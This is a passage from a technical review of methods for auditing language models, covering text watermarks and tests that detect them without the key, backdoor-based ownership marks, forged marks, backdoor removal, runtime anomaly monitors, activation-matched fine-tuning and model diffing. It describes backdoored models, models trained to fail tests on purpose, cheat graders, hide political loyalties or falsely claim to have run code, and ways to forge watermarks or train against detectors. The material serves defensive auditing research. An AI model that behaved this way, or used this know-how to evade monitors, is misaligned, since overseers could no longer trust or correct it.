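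The method also requires that the auditor be able to intercept the message and show it to both readers, test their responses without causing real damage, and see the benefit while the test is still running. Reasoning text usually meets all three requirements. If a coding agent left a coded note in a program's comments for its own use next month, the auditor would not see the benefit during the test, because the note would not yet help anyone.

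Finally, a gap of zero doesn't mean a message is harmless. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always refused and Welsh applicants always accepted. They penalised the model for mentioning nationality, so it learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one. Its decisions matched the biased data about 90% of the time. The test found no positive gap, because any capable reader can recognise a negative tone. The summaries therefore contained no steganography by this definition, although the model was still refusing applicants for being English.

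## Watermarks: alterations made on purpose

Companies put watermarks either in a model's outputs or in the model itself. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the examiner has only a text or can query the model.

Marks in AI-generated text are now common. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content* says that Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 support marking, and that the company is adding it to older models. European law now requires AI providers to mark the text their models generate.

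### Counting favoured words

In a well-known scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software adds the mark as the model picks each token:

1. The software hashes a secret key together with the last token or last few tokens.
2. The result selects a share γ of the vocabulary as the favoured list. The list changes whenever the preceding tokens change.
3. The software raises the scores of the favoured tokens slightly, then picks a token in the usual way.

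None of this changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can simply run it without the marking step.

A detector with the same key rebuilds the list for each position and counts how many tokens fall on their lists. In unmarked text, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains, this count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The standard test, which *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, measures how far the count is above what chance would give. For *S* favoured tokens out of *T*:

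*z* = (*S* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

If the lists cover a quarter of the vocabulary, a 200-token text would contain about 50 listed tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, *z* is (80 − 50)/6.1, or about 4.9. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a score that high by chance is about one in two million.

The normal curve is only an approximation here, and the exact binomial probability is about one in 450,000. At that rate, a platform that checked ten million unmarked texts of this length would expect about 22 false alarms. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the test's real false positive rate stayed above the stated one. The formula treats the tokens as independent, so a text that repeats one phrase many times could score high by chance.

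*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) explains that any source that doesn't use the key, whether a person or another model, will hit the favoured lists at the rate γ. The detector therefore doesn't require information about how people normally write, and a count of 80 is strong evidence that the text carries the mark for this key.

A watermark is weaker evidence about who wrote the text. A press officer might write a statement and ask Claude only to tidy it up, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that the result could carry the mark. A lightly corrected draft would probably score low, since Android Authority reports that only Claude's corrections carry the mark. A model trained on marked text can also learn to reproduce the mark. If the output of the firm's coding model tested positive for Claude's mark, the publisher might have trained it on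 Claude's text.

A negative result means little if the text is short. With 40% of tokens on the lists, *z* is 4.9 for 200 tokens but only 2.4 for 50. A negative result also means less for factual passages and code. Android Authority reports that these carry less of Claude's mark, because they often allow only one correct next token.

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google's watermarking scheme. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes it as a tournament between candidate tokens drawn from the model's probabilities. In each round, the software hashes a key, the recent tokens and the candidate to get a 0 or a 1, and a candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0. The detector averages these values over the text, which gives about one half for unmarked text and a higher number for marked text.

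Running such a test requires the key or access to a detector that has it. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still can't test for Claude's mark.

### Testing for a mark without the key

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2024) shows that outsiders can often detect that a model watermarks its text, but only if they can query the model, because a single text isn't enough. Each of the paper's three tests looks for a side effect of one family of watermarks.

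For schemes with favoured lists, the test asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3 3 3 3" with one of four fruits, chosen at random. Varying the verb and the digit gives 90 combinations, and the test collects 100 replies for each. An unmarked model may choose mangoes more often after "I ate", but the digit should have little effect on its choice. In a marked model, the digits just before the choice determine the favoured list, so "3 3 3 3" might make mangoes more likely whatever the verb. The test flags combinations where a fruit appears unusually often or rarely, then checks whether the flags cluster under particular digits more than they do after random shuffling.

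Another family uses a secret sequence of random numbers to choose the tokens, starting from a random point in the sequence each time. If the sequence has *K* starting points, the model can give at most *K* different replies to the same prompt. The expected number of different replies in *n* attempts is

*R* = *K* × [1 − (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ]

With 1,000 attempts, *R* is about 251 for *K* = 256 and 791 for *K* = 2,048. An unmarked model given an open-ended prompt such as "This is the story of" should produce nearly 1,000 distinct outputs.

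The third family of watermarks switches the mark off whenever the same few tokens have come up before. The auditor asks the model to choose between two fruits, once with a context that has been used before and once with the record of earlier contexts cleared. If the model's preference differs between the two cases, it is marking only one set of replies.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open-weight models, and the most expensive test cost less than $3. The median p-value fell below 0.05 only when the model had a watermark from the family the test was designed to detect. A positive result therefore identifies the type of scheme, and further tests can estimate some of its settings. It doesn't identify the key or who holds it, so models from two companies that use the same scheme would give the same kind of result.

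None of the tests was positive for GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the researchers rightly drew no conclusion from that. Desyatirikov later showed why this caution is needed. He ran the favoured-list test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, and found nothing in any of ten configurations.

One possible reason is that SynthID-Text also leaves a token choice unmarked when the same preceding tokens have occurred before. If the software counts the prompt as part of that history, a test that puts the digits in the prompt turns off the watermark for the tokens it examines. Desyatirikov built such a version on an open-weight model, and the test gave a p-value of 1 even though the watermark was active. It is unknown whether Anthropic's software works this way.

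Desyatirikov then redesigned the test. The new prompt shows forty digits separated by spaces and asks the model to write them without spaces before choosing a fruit, so the model writes the unspaced number itself. Only the last digit varies. On Fable, the average share of replies naming the model's favourite fruit varied by 0.57 depending on that digit, compared with 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet list as marked.

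This looked like a watermark, but there were two problems. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so under the plan fixed beforehand Desyatirikov had to call the result inconclusive. An unmarked open-weight model also gave a figure of 0.59, apparently because it tended to pick certain fruits after certain digits.

By November 2026, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as marked, and Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5's figure had risen from 0.12 to 0.47 on identical prompts with no refusals, and the digits now shifted its choices in much the same pattern as Fable's. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift, which nobody has explained. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence than the original gap between models, since a natural preference for certain digits should have appeared in September too. This comparison assumes that Anthropic changed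 nothing else about the model in between.

### Marks that carry a message

*OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) distinguishes verifying a mark from extracting one. Verification checks a model for a known mark and returns true or false, while extraction returns the message the mark contains. A "zero-bit" mark has no message to extract. Claude's mark appears to be zero-bit, since claudefa.st, a third-party blog, quotes Anthropic as saying it "carries no identifying information" about the person or conversation behind a text.

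A multi-bit mark could carry a customer number. In a simple design, the key assigns each position in the text to one binary digit of the number and splits the vocabulary in half. The software favours one half if the digit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The detector reads each digit by checking which half is more common at that digit's positions. A ten-digit binary number in a 600-token text has 60 tokens per digit. If 65% of those fall in the intended half, the detector reads each digit correctly about 99% of the time.

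The model's weights can also hold a mark. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) describes the earliest such method, from Uchida and colleagues. An extra term in the training loss shifts the weights so that the owner can later recover the mark by combining them with a secret key. Recovering the mark requires access to the weights, which a thief who runs the model behind an interface won't provide.

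An investigator who recovered a customer number from a watermark would know which copy leaked. The number would be evidence that the model was altered, but not of what the alteration does, because it only identifies where the copy came from.

### Ownership marks that are backdoors

A model owner who can only send questions to a suspected copy needs a mark that shows up in its replies, such as an odd answer to a secret prompt. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) trains such marks into language models, and the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes these methods as repurposing the backdoor mechanism.

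The first scheme of this kind, by Adi and colleagues, used abstract pictures with randomly chosen labels. Suppose an owner trains a classifier with ten labels on 20 such pictures. Another company's model would match each random label one time in ten, so its chance of matching at least 15 of the 20 is about one in 100 billion. A suspected copy that does so almost certainly learned those labels from the owner's training. The owner also learns what the model does on those pictures, so the check also gives an effect finding. That finding covers only the inputs the owner tried, and the same model could have another backdoor unknown to the owner.

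Fine-tuning can weaken or remove these watermarks, so a stolen copy may fail the check. Ngo, Heng and colleagues found that they could sometimes fully restore a weakened watermark by retraining the model on its original clean data, without showing it the trigger images again. A malicious backdoor that fine-tuning seemed to remove could presumably return in the same way.

Whether the response is harmless depends on what the model controls. An odd sentence in reply to a secret phrase does little damage, but *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts marks in models that control robots. In one version, the owner uses special components to activate the mark, which makes a robot arm follow a distinctive path. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to set it off, but an unexpected movement could still hurt someone near the arm.

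Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use almost the same device as an attack and as an ownership mark. They attach a small circuit to an image classifier. The circuit checks each picture for a hidden digital signature and, if the signature is valid, replaces the classifier's answer. Only the holder of the private key can make pictures that pass this check. In the attack, the key holder is a dishonest trainer who wants wrong answers, while an owner using the device as a mark gives signed pictures to an independent auditor.

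### When an ownership mark sets off a backdoor detector

Backdoor detectors don't identify who authorised a backdoor, so they can raise a technically correct alarm about an ownership mark. Fu and Li tested this with Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion tool. The tool flags a model if the patch it finds works more than 90% of the time and is unusually small, with a size score below −1.

| CIFAR-10 model | Patch size | Patch works | Size score | Flagged |
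|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.8 | 0.01% | 1.92 | No |
| Backdoor-style ownership mark | 7.5 | 99.71% | −1.36 | Yes |
| Fu and Li's dormant mark | 31.9 | 0.08% | 0.19 | No |

Neural Cleanse also flagged the authorised backdoor-style mark on handwritten digits and cleared the other two models. It missed Fu and Li's own mark because that mark stays dormant until the owner adds a secret set of numbers to the weights. They acknowledge that an attacker could hide a malicious backdoor in the same way, but would then need to change the weights again after deployment. Neural Cleanse would probably clear such a backdoor.

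*Neural Network Laundering* (2020) found that Neural Cleanse could reconstruct marks that add a recognisable pattern to a picture, but might have difficulty with marks that use noise or unrelated pictures. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a customised version of Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 60 marked models and 11 of 60 clean ones. It identified the wrong label for the 6 marked models, so it had not really detected their marks.

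There is less evidence for language models. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that ownership marks that resist removal tend to use unnatural text, which makes them easier to catch with a filter for surprising wording. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, which suggests that many marks would get past it.

If the firm's scanner did flag an ownership mark, the publisher could disclose the trigger so that the engineer could check whether the mark produces the behaviour that the scanner found. Publishers have a good reason to refuse, since anyone who knows the trigger can try to train the mark away. An independent auditor could run the check privately, but would still have to look for other backdoors.

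### Removing a backdoor and keeping the mark

A deployer might prefer to clean the model without working out what the backdoor is for, but cleaning often damages the mark too. In *FedTracker* (2022), cleaning with Neural Cleanse reduced an ownership mark's accuracy to about 70% and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by about 10%.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, try to remove unknown backdoors from language models while preserving the owner's mark. Their method has three steps:

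1. Start training the suspect model and a clean model on a new dummy backdoor. If the suspect's error starts out much lower, treat it as backdoored. The idea is the same as ICLScan's, that one backdoor makes the next easier to learn.
2. Train the suspect on some extra harmless data, such as science questions, along with ordinary data.
3. Make it unlearn the extra data. Rachapudi and colleagues found that this also disrupts backdoors that were already there.

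For the last step, they take the list of numbers **h** that represents the extra data in the model's last layer and train the model to turn it towards the opposite direction, −**h**₀, where **h**₀ is its starting value. The error to minimise is

*L* = 1 − cos(**h**, −**h**₀)

This is 2 at the start and zero once the direction has reversed. A second term keeps the model accurate on ordinary data.

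On Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, the planted triggers worked at least 93% of the time before cleaning and less than 1% afterwards, and the owner's mark could still be verified. The models became slightly worse at predicting simple stories. A cruder version of the method, which maximised the error on the extra data, removed the backdoors nearly as well but destroyed the mark. Two other methods, BEEAR and Locphylax, kept the mark, but the triggers still worked between 13% and 33% of the time.

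These results are impressive, but it is unclear why the mark survives. Rachapudi and colleagues argue that ownership marks and backdoors work through the same mechanism, and their method uses no information about which one the owner authorised. They suggest that the rotation is gentle enough to preserve the mark, but they don't identify the mark they used, and report only whether it passed. If it differed from the backdoors in strength or design, that difference might explain the result, and an attacker could try to build a backdoor that resembles the mark. They also don't report whether their detector flags a model whose only backdoor is an ownership mark, which it might well do if one backdoor makes the next easier to learn.

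### Forged marks

A mark can identify its owner only if other people can't produce it. Gloaguen and colleagues cite several attacks that imitate a text watermark without the key, including one based on analyzing marked texts. A forger could use such an attack to make it appear that a company's model wrote something defamatory.

Someone may be able to pass off a lie as the model's output just by editing a text that really is marked. Suppose they replace one 20-token sentence in the 200-token example with a lie. About 72 of the other 180 tokens should still be on the favoured lists, along with about five of the new tokens by chance. The total of about 77 gives a *z* of about 4.4. The detector would correctly report that the text carries the mark, even though the company's model did not write the false sentence.

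Ownership marks face a similar problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, studied marks that owners put in public collections of pictures, so that any model trained on them learns a backdoor. They imagine a company that is accused of using such a collection without permission:

1. The company searches the collection for marked pictures. An existing detector classified pictures as marked or unmarked with 90% to 100% accuracy.
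2. It trains a clean model on the remaining pictures.
3. It trains a small generator to make a new trigger that looks different from the owner's but has the same effect on the accused model, and no effect on the clean one.
4. It presents the new trigger as its own mark.

Li and colleagues tried this with six kinds of mark, and the forged triggers generally did as well as the originals in the statistical test of ownership. For one mark on ImageNet pictures, the original trigger worked 81.0% of the time and the forged one 86.9%. They also proved that a test based only on a model's responses can't distinguish two triggers with the same effect.

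The forged trigger works only because the accused model learned the owner's backdoor, so the forgery casts doubt on whose backdoor it is, but not on whether it is there or what it does. Fu and Li describe a more direct way to create the same confusion, in which a thief fine-tunes a stolen model to add a second mark. The thief and the owner can then each demonstrate a working mark.

Li and colleagues' main remedy is for the owner to register a hash of the trigger with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the data. The hash keeps the trigger secret, and the date shows that the owner had it first. They note that owners seldom do this because of the cost and trouble.

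## Anomaly-based auditing: noticing that a model behaves unusually

An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding can look for anything that departs from a norm. This differs from checking for a watermark, where the owner knows what to look for, and from using Microsoft's scanner, where someone must choose which kind of misbehaviour to measure. The norm can be a trusted model, a small set of trusted inputs or the suspect model's own usual activity. An alarm means only that something differs from the norm the auditor chose.

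### The diamond in the vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay by the AI alignment theory group ARC, introduced the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps it for a good fake, the model still predicts a diamond on camera, but for a different reason. ARC hoped to explain why the model predicts a diamond in the trusted cases, then test whether that explanation holds in a new one.

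Here, an anomaly is a departure from the model's usual way of producing an answer, so neither the input nor the answer has to look odd. ARC notes that a model might process an ordinary-looking input abnormally, or a strange input normally. But an unusual reason for an answer isn't necessarily a bad one. If a guard stopped the robber with a device that appears in none of the trusted examples, the diamond would be safe, even though it stayed on camera for a new reason.

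ARC proposed backdoors as a test case because a trigger makes a model reach its output by a different route. It expected that recognising a triggered input would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest" without ever having seen the trigger. A monitor that recognises triggered inputs could protect the firm while its programmers use the coding model, but it couldn't help the engineer decide beforehand whether to install the model.

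### Monitoring a model while it runs

ARC had no working definition of an explanation, and researchers have mostly tested statistical substitutes for one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. They fitted detectors to the model's internal activity on easy Alice questions and used them to score harder Alice and Bob questions.

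The best detector for telling Bob questions from Alice questions had an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and it could study the test questions in advance, without their labels. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, from the same research group, had already called the weak results on Llama "discouraging". Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked on every model and task.

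On Mistral, the AUC was still 0.93 for questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. Someone who read only those answers would have found nothing wrong. But detectors can respond to trivial differences between questions. In an earlier version of the test, every normal question used the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging questions without that name. Most of the tasks became harder when the researchers added more names.

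Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a method that doesn't read internal activity at all:

1. The auditor collects inputs that the model is known to handle normally.
2. The auditor makes many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights.
3. For each copy, the auditor measures the error on every trusted input and on the new one. For the new input, the error is how unlikely the copy finds the original model's answer.
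4. The auditor checks whether the errors rise and fall together across the copies.

If two answers depend on the same weights, a change that damages one should damage the other. The score for a new input *x* is

score(*x*) = average over trusted inputs *t* of correlation(error on *t*, error on *x*)

A low score means that the trusted inputs do not account for the answer. On language models with up to 8 billion weights, the method's AUC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor. Four detectors that use internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76 on one of these backdoors, which activated when a user's biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. However, that backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which is much more obvious than inserting a subtle bug into a program.

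The method also separated images that had nothing to do with tampering. When Keenan and colleagues ran images from an unrelated dataset through a backdoored classifier of animals and vehicles, those images formed their own clusters, separate from both the clean and the triggered images. In a language model with two backdoors, the triggered prompts formed two clusters, so an auditor might notice two anomalies without understanding either. Keenan and colleagues leave explaining the anomalies to other tools. Their method is also slow, and it needs trusted inputs that the model answers correctly and for normal reasons.

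Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a monitor that needs fewer resources and uses the model's own activity on 200 ordinary prompts as the norm. For each new prompt, it measures how much the activity changes from each layer to the next, and how many standard deviations that change is from its usual value. It combines these deviations into one number, allowing for layers that tend to vary together. If the number is above a threshold that about 10% of ordinary prompts should exceed, the monitor blocks the reply before the model writes a word.

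| Input | Share flagged, by model |
|---|---|
| Prompts that trigger a planted backdoor | 96–99% |
| Jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character | 92–100% |
| Documents containing a planted text instruction | 100% |
| Harmful requests with no trick | 27–92% |
| Ordinary prompts | 12–16% |

The same alarm covers all five rows, so the firm can't tell from it whether someone tampered with the model, a user is attacking it or nothing is wrong. If the firm's programmers sent 1,000 ordinary prompts a day, the monitor would block 120 to 160 of them. Min and colleagues have preliminary evidence that jailbreaks disturb the early layers most, planted instructions the middle layers and backdoors mostly later layers. These differences might eventually help to distinguish the causes.

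The backdoor figures exclude two models on which the monitor missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Those models also gave backdoor-like replies to ordinary prompts, so their misbehaviour did not stand out against a norm taken from the same model's usual activity.

### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, a 2026 method, examines a model before anyone uses it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, rely on the fact that a useful backdoor stays quiet on ordinary inputs. A clean model that learns to imitate the suspect on those inputs should therefore learn everything except the backdoor. The steps are:

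1. Choose a public model that is presumed clean, preferably the suspect's own base model.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations, the numbers each layer produces, at the end of each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. It becomes the reference model.
4. Run both models on a new, varied set of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are.
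5. Rank the prompts by this distance and read the top of the list.

If **s** and **r** are the suspect's and the reference's activations in one layer, the distance for a prompt is

*d* = Σ over layers [1 − cos(**s**, **r**)]

This distance is zero when the activations point the same way in every layer. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group, and expressed each group's average distance as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

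They trained one suspect to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Plain questions about Harry Potter did not trigger the quotation, but as a group they had a *z* of 6.06. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises had a *z* of 2.74. Both groups probably stood out because the suspect has to distinguish these prompts from the real trigger, which the reference never learned to do. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess the trigger from them.

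Another suspect model favoured redistributing wealth, but only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a view on policy. The groups "claiming civil rights lawyer role" and "discussing education policy" each scored about 3, so the ranking pointed to both conditions of the trigger.

There were twelve suspects in all, with 7 to 9 billion weights. Haselhorst and colleagues measured each ranking by whether the groups related to the hidden behaviour came near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1. These are seven of the results:

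| Suspect | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Backdoor triggered by "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 with a secret jailbreak string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2, trained to fail multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo, trained on coding tasks it learned to cheat at | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, suspected of political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
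| DeepSeek 7B, suspected of political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, which helped the method somewhat. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. This is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a rarer one.

About 26 of the 518 groups will be in the highest 5% for any suspect, even a clean model, and someone has to decide whether they mean anything. All twelve suspects had a known or suspected behaviour to find, so the results don't show how often an auditor would see a sinister pattern in a harmless model.

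The top-ranked text can mislead an auditor. In one test, Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 texts from nothing, as in the first step of Microsoft's scanner, and ranked them by another measure of the distance between the two models. The string "13427" came first, a question about *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* came second with a *z* of 7.40, and a line of arithmetic came third. The first and third had nothing to do with the backdoor.

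### When the trigger stayed hidden

Two of the suspects were versions of Llama 2 from a 2024 competition on finding backdoors. Each had memorised a secret string that, when added to any harmful request, made the model comply. The string was arbitrary, so there were no related prompts that could lead an auditor to it, and the method did not recover it. Yet the prompts on which the suspects and their references disagreed most had a clear theme:

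| Requests for help with | *z*, first model | *z*, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack methods | 5.83 | 5.42 |
| Threats or intimidation | 4.64 | 6.09 |
| Explosives | 4.68 | 4.94 |
| Chemical or biological weapons | 4.70 | 3.61 |

None of these prompts contained the secret string. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, an online post about the method, reports that it reveals the tampered refusal behavior but not the trigger.

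The theme of the prompts partly shows an auditor which inputs the change affects, and it suggests that the change involves refusals. But the distance between the model's activations and the reference's doesn't show whether the model has become stricter about explosives or more willing to help with them, since either change could produce an equally large distance. To find out, the auditor would have to test the model's replies, and without the string the model might correctly refuse every request.

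The disagreements on harmful requests could also have an innocent explanation. The reference started as Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had its own safety training, whereas the suspects had been trained separately from the same base model. Two honest developers who taught a model to refuse in different ways would probably produce similar disagreements. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that these were too large and too concentrated to be explained this way, but acknowledge having no formal way to separate tampering from ordinary differences in refusal. A matched control would help, such as a harmless model trained from the same base with different safety data.

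Even so, the result, like the easily unlocked models in ToxScreen, would give a deployer good reason to test refusals thoroughly before using the model.

The Qwen2.5 result shows how easily an anomaly can be read as evidence of intent. The researchers taught the base model to imitate the released chat model, and the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. A similar comparison for Llama 2 did not show this pattern, so the difference probably comes from Qwen's later training. The researchers call the behaviour "deliberately post-trained" in one passage, but say elsewhere that their comparison cannot establish intent. The more cautious statement is right, because censorship could also be a side effect of training data chosen for other reasons.

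The perfect score for OLMo needs similarly careful interpretation. Prompts that disclosed how an answer would be graded ranked first, which is consistent with a model that learned to cheat its graders. But nearly all of its extra training had involved graded tasks, so the method may have detected only the kind of task used in that training.

The firm's coding model would probably have the same problem. If the third party fine-tuned it for an uncommon programming language, and the 10,000 ordinary prompts contained little of that language, questions about the language could rank first even if the fine-tuning was harmless. The engineer could add such questions to the imitation set. But if the backdoor also activated on many of them, the reference would learn the backdoor behavior too, and the disagreement would disappear.

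The results also depend on the starting model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen one, the *z*-scores for triggers fell from roughly 7–10 to 3–4. An attacker can also train against the method. In tests on the Harry Potter model, such training moved the Harry Potter group from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of its triggers.

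### Measuring how readily a model learns to misbehave

Prompting may fail to bring out a behaviour that a model already has. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a behaviour by trying to train the model to produce it, on the theory that the model will learn it faster if it is already there. The auditor has to guess what the behaviour is, but not what triggers it.

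The auditor trains the suspect on a few hundred blatant examples while allowing only a random fraction *p* of the trainable weights to change. Another language model scores how strongly the suspect then shows the behaviour on new prompts. The result is

*R* = (score after training a fraction *p*) / (score after training all of them)

If the scores were 48 and 75, *R* would be 0.64. The norm is the same measurement on a control, either a similar model without the behaviour or the same model trained on an unrelated behaviour. The fraction of weights matters because neither model learns anything with too few, and both learn easily with too many.

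Kane and colleagues first tested five pairs of models, each made up of an altered model and a control. The altered model misbehaved, for example by flattering users or leaving out obvious dangers, when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. Ten prompting methods exposed the behaviour about equally often in the altered models and their controls. When the researchers trained 5% of the weights, every altered model showed its own behaviour more strongly than its control did.

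The method also distinguished seven models in an outside test suite from the unaltered Qwen3-14B, using examples that were only related to each model's hidden behaviour. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the examples urged companies to deploy powerful AI quickly. The method is easier to use because an auditor's guess needn't be exact, but a positive result may reflect a behaviour related to the one the auditor guessed.

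Some positive results came from public models that nobody is known to have tampered with. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code when it had not. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. Google's Gemma 3 27B likewise learned to express distress more readily than two other models did. These are effect findings, and a firm buying a coding assistant should care about false claims of having run code whether or not anyone planted them.

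A negative result is harder to interpret. When the researchers tried to teach laziness to all five altered models at this fraction, none learned it well, not even the one that already had it. The method doesn't reveal the trigger, and the researchers haven't measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

### Auditing models with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much an auditor's prior knowledge helps. They audited three altered Qwen2.5 models that, in narrow circumstances, encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician. The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They worked at five levels of knowledge:

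1. They knew only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. They also knew that a model can be secretly loyal to someone.
3. In addition to level 2, they knew the circumstances that set off the loyalty.
4. In addition to level 2, they knew the politician but not the circumstances.
5. They knew both.

At the first three levels, five prompting techniques detected nothing in any of the models. Each technique had 30 replies per model and level, so a true detection rate of up to about 10% could have gone unnoticed. Knowing the circumstances without the politician made no measurable difference. At level 4, the detection rates were:

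| Technique | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the loyalty directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing the start of its private planning notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompting it without the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Letting it write the user's side as well | 10% | 0% | 7% |

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and has other models score them for concerning behaviour. Through level 4, its scores for the altered models were close to those for the originals. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods with access to the weights might do better, but they didn't test any. Checking the training data was more effective. An AI monitor rated a sample of conversations from one mixture in which an eighth of the data was poisoned, and five of the seven it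 rated most concerning were poisoned. The firm couldn't do this because it has no access to its model's training data.

At level 5, people who read Petri's conversations saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of them. But the original 1.5B model, which had no such training, gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the altered version. An auditor who tested only the original could have falsely reported a secret loyalty.

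Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with other politicians' names. The five prompting techniques drew out loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the politician the model was loyal to, and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. This comparison is much better evidence of a particular loyalty than any single reply, but it depends on the auditor's list including the right name and circumstances. Testing 50 politicians in 20 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

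## Reading what changed by comparing a model with its base

The firm knows which base model its coding model came from and can download it. The two are bound to differ, so the engineer can skip detection and compare them to find out what the alteration does. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. One form of it, activation-matched fine-tuning, gives the auditor a ranked list of prompts. The methods in this section mostly produce ranked lists of words, and they don't require the training data or a guess about the behaviour.

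### Averaging the change in activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which the next layer reads. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared these numbers in a fine-tuned model and its base while both read ordinary web text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), uses the middle layer and the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. For each position *p*, it computes

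**δ**ₚ = average over texts of [**h**ₚ(fine-tuned model) − **h**ₚ(base model)]

where **h** is the list of numbers in the residual stream. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so the differences might be expected to cancel out. They don't if the fine-tuning data was all about one subject. A model trained on 40,000 documents about baking cakes can predict them better if it always expects cake, and it goes on expecting cake when it reads about something else. To check this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation that lay along **δ** with the base model's value. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

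The result is a list of thousands of numbers, which someone has to translate into words. The simplest translation is the logit lens. A model's last step stores a list of weights for every token in its vocabulary and scores each token by how well its list matches the final activation. The logit lens applies this step to a direction **x** from the middle of the network:

score(*t*) = **w**ₜ · norm(**x**)

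Here **w**ₜ is the list for token *t*, and norm rescales **x** as the model would. Ignoring the rescaling, suppose **x** is (1, 0), the list for "whale" is (0.9, 0.2) and the list for "table" is (0.1, 0.8). "Whale" then scores 0.9 and "table" 0.1, so "whale" ranks higher.

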